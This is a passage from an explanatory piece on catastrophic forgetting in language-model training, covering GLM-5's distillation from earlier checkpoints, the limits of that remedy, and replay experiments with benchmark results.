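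*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, acknowledges the problem directly. It warns that optimising for one objective after another can lead to cumulative loss of earlier skills, and it makes recovery the final stage of training. The finished checkpoints of the earlier SFT and reinforcement-learning stages become teachers. The current model answers prompts from the teachers' own training sets, and each token gets the advantage

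log [t(token) / p(token)]

where t is the probability under the earlier checkpoint and p the probability under the current model. This is the same kind of token-by-token reward as in SDFT, except that the teacher is an earlier checkpoint. Every token gets its own signal, so the method needs only one answer per prompt, where GRPO needs several to compare.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a teacher of this kind "a memory of a previous training stage". It distinguishes this use from distillation in DeepSeek-V4, which combines separately trained experts. Because the experts are trained in parallel, training one doesn't overwrite what another has learned, but the student still has to learn from all of them without losing its existing knowledge.

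GLM-5's remedy protects only some of the model's knowledge. Its teacher models have all been through alignment training, so any fact lost in the first round of SFT is missing from all of them. The prompts come from reinforcement-learning datasets, so facts unrelated to those prompts also get little protection. The KL penalty in InstructGPT had a similar limitation.

A convincing test of such a remedy would compare the final model with the checkpoint just before distillation and with a copy that had the same amount of ordinary further training. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer by running a sequence of distillation stages with and without replay, a remedy that also trains the model towards its previous version. The stages cover logic, mathematics and code, followed by others such as instruction following. Replay raised the average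 score compared with plain sequential distillation.

Forgetting was uneven in the plain sequence. On GYM, a reasoning test, the score rose from 34.25 after the logic stage to 43.24 after mathematics, then fell to 30.55 after code. On MuSR, another reasoning test, it started at 46.74, fell below 39.33 after mathematics, and rose to 39.33 after code. The mathematics scores changed little after the mathematics stage. On-policy distillation alone therefore doesn't prevent forgetting, and the damage from a new stage depends heavily on which earlier skill one tests.

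Part of the rise on GYM came from the scoring. The model switched to a different answer format during the mathematics stage, and when the researchers also accepted the old format, its score after the logic stage was already 40.08. The real gain was therefore about 3 points instead of 9, but the scoring doesn't explain the fall of nearly 13 points after the code stage.

Results from robot-control models also suggest that reinforcement learning alone does not prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that these models can learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting. On-policy training was only one of the factors responsible, and removing any one of them brought catastrophic forgetting back.
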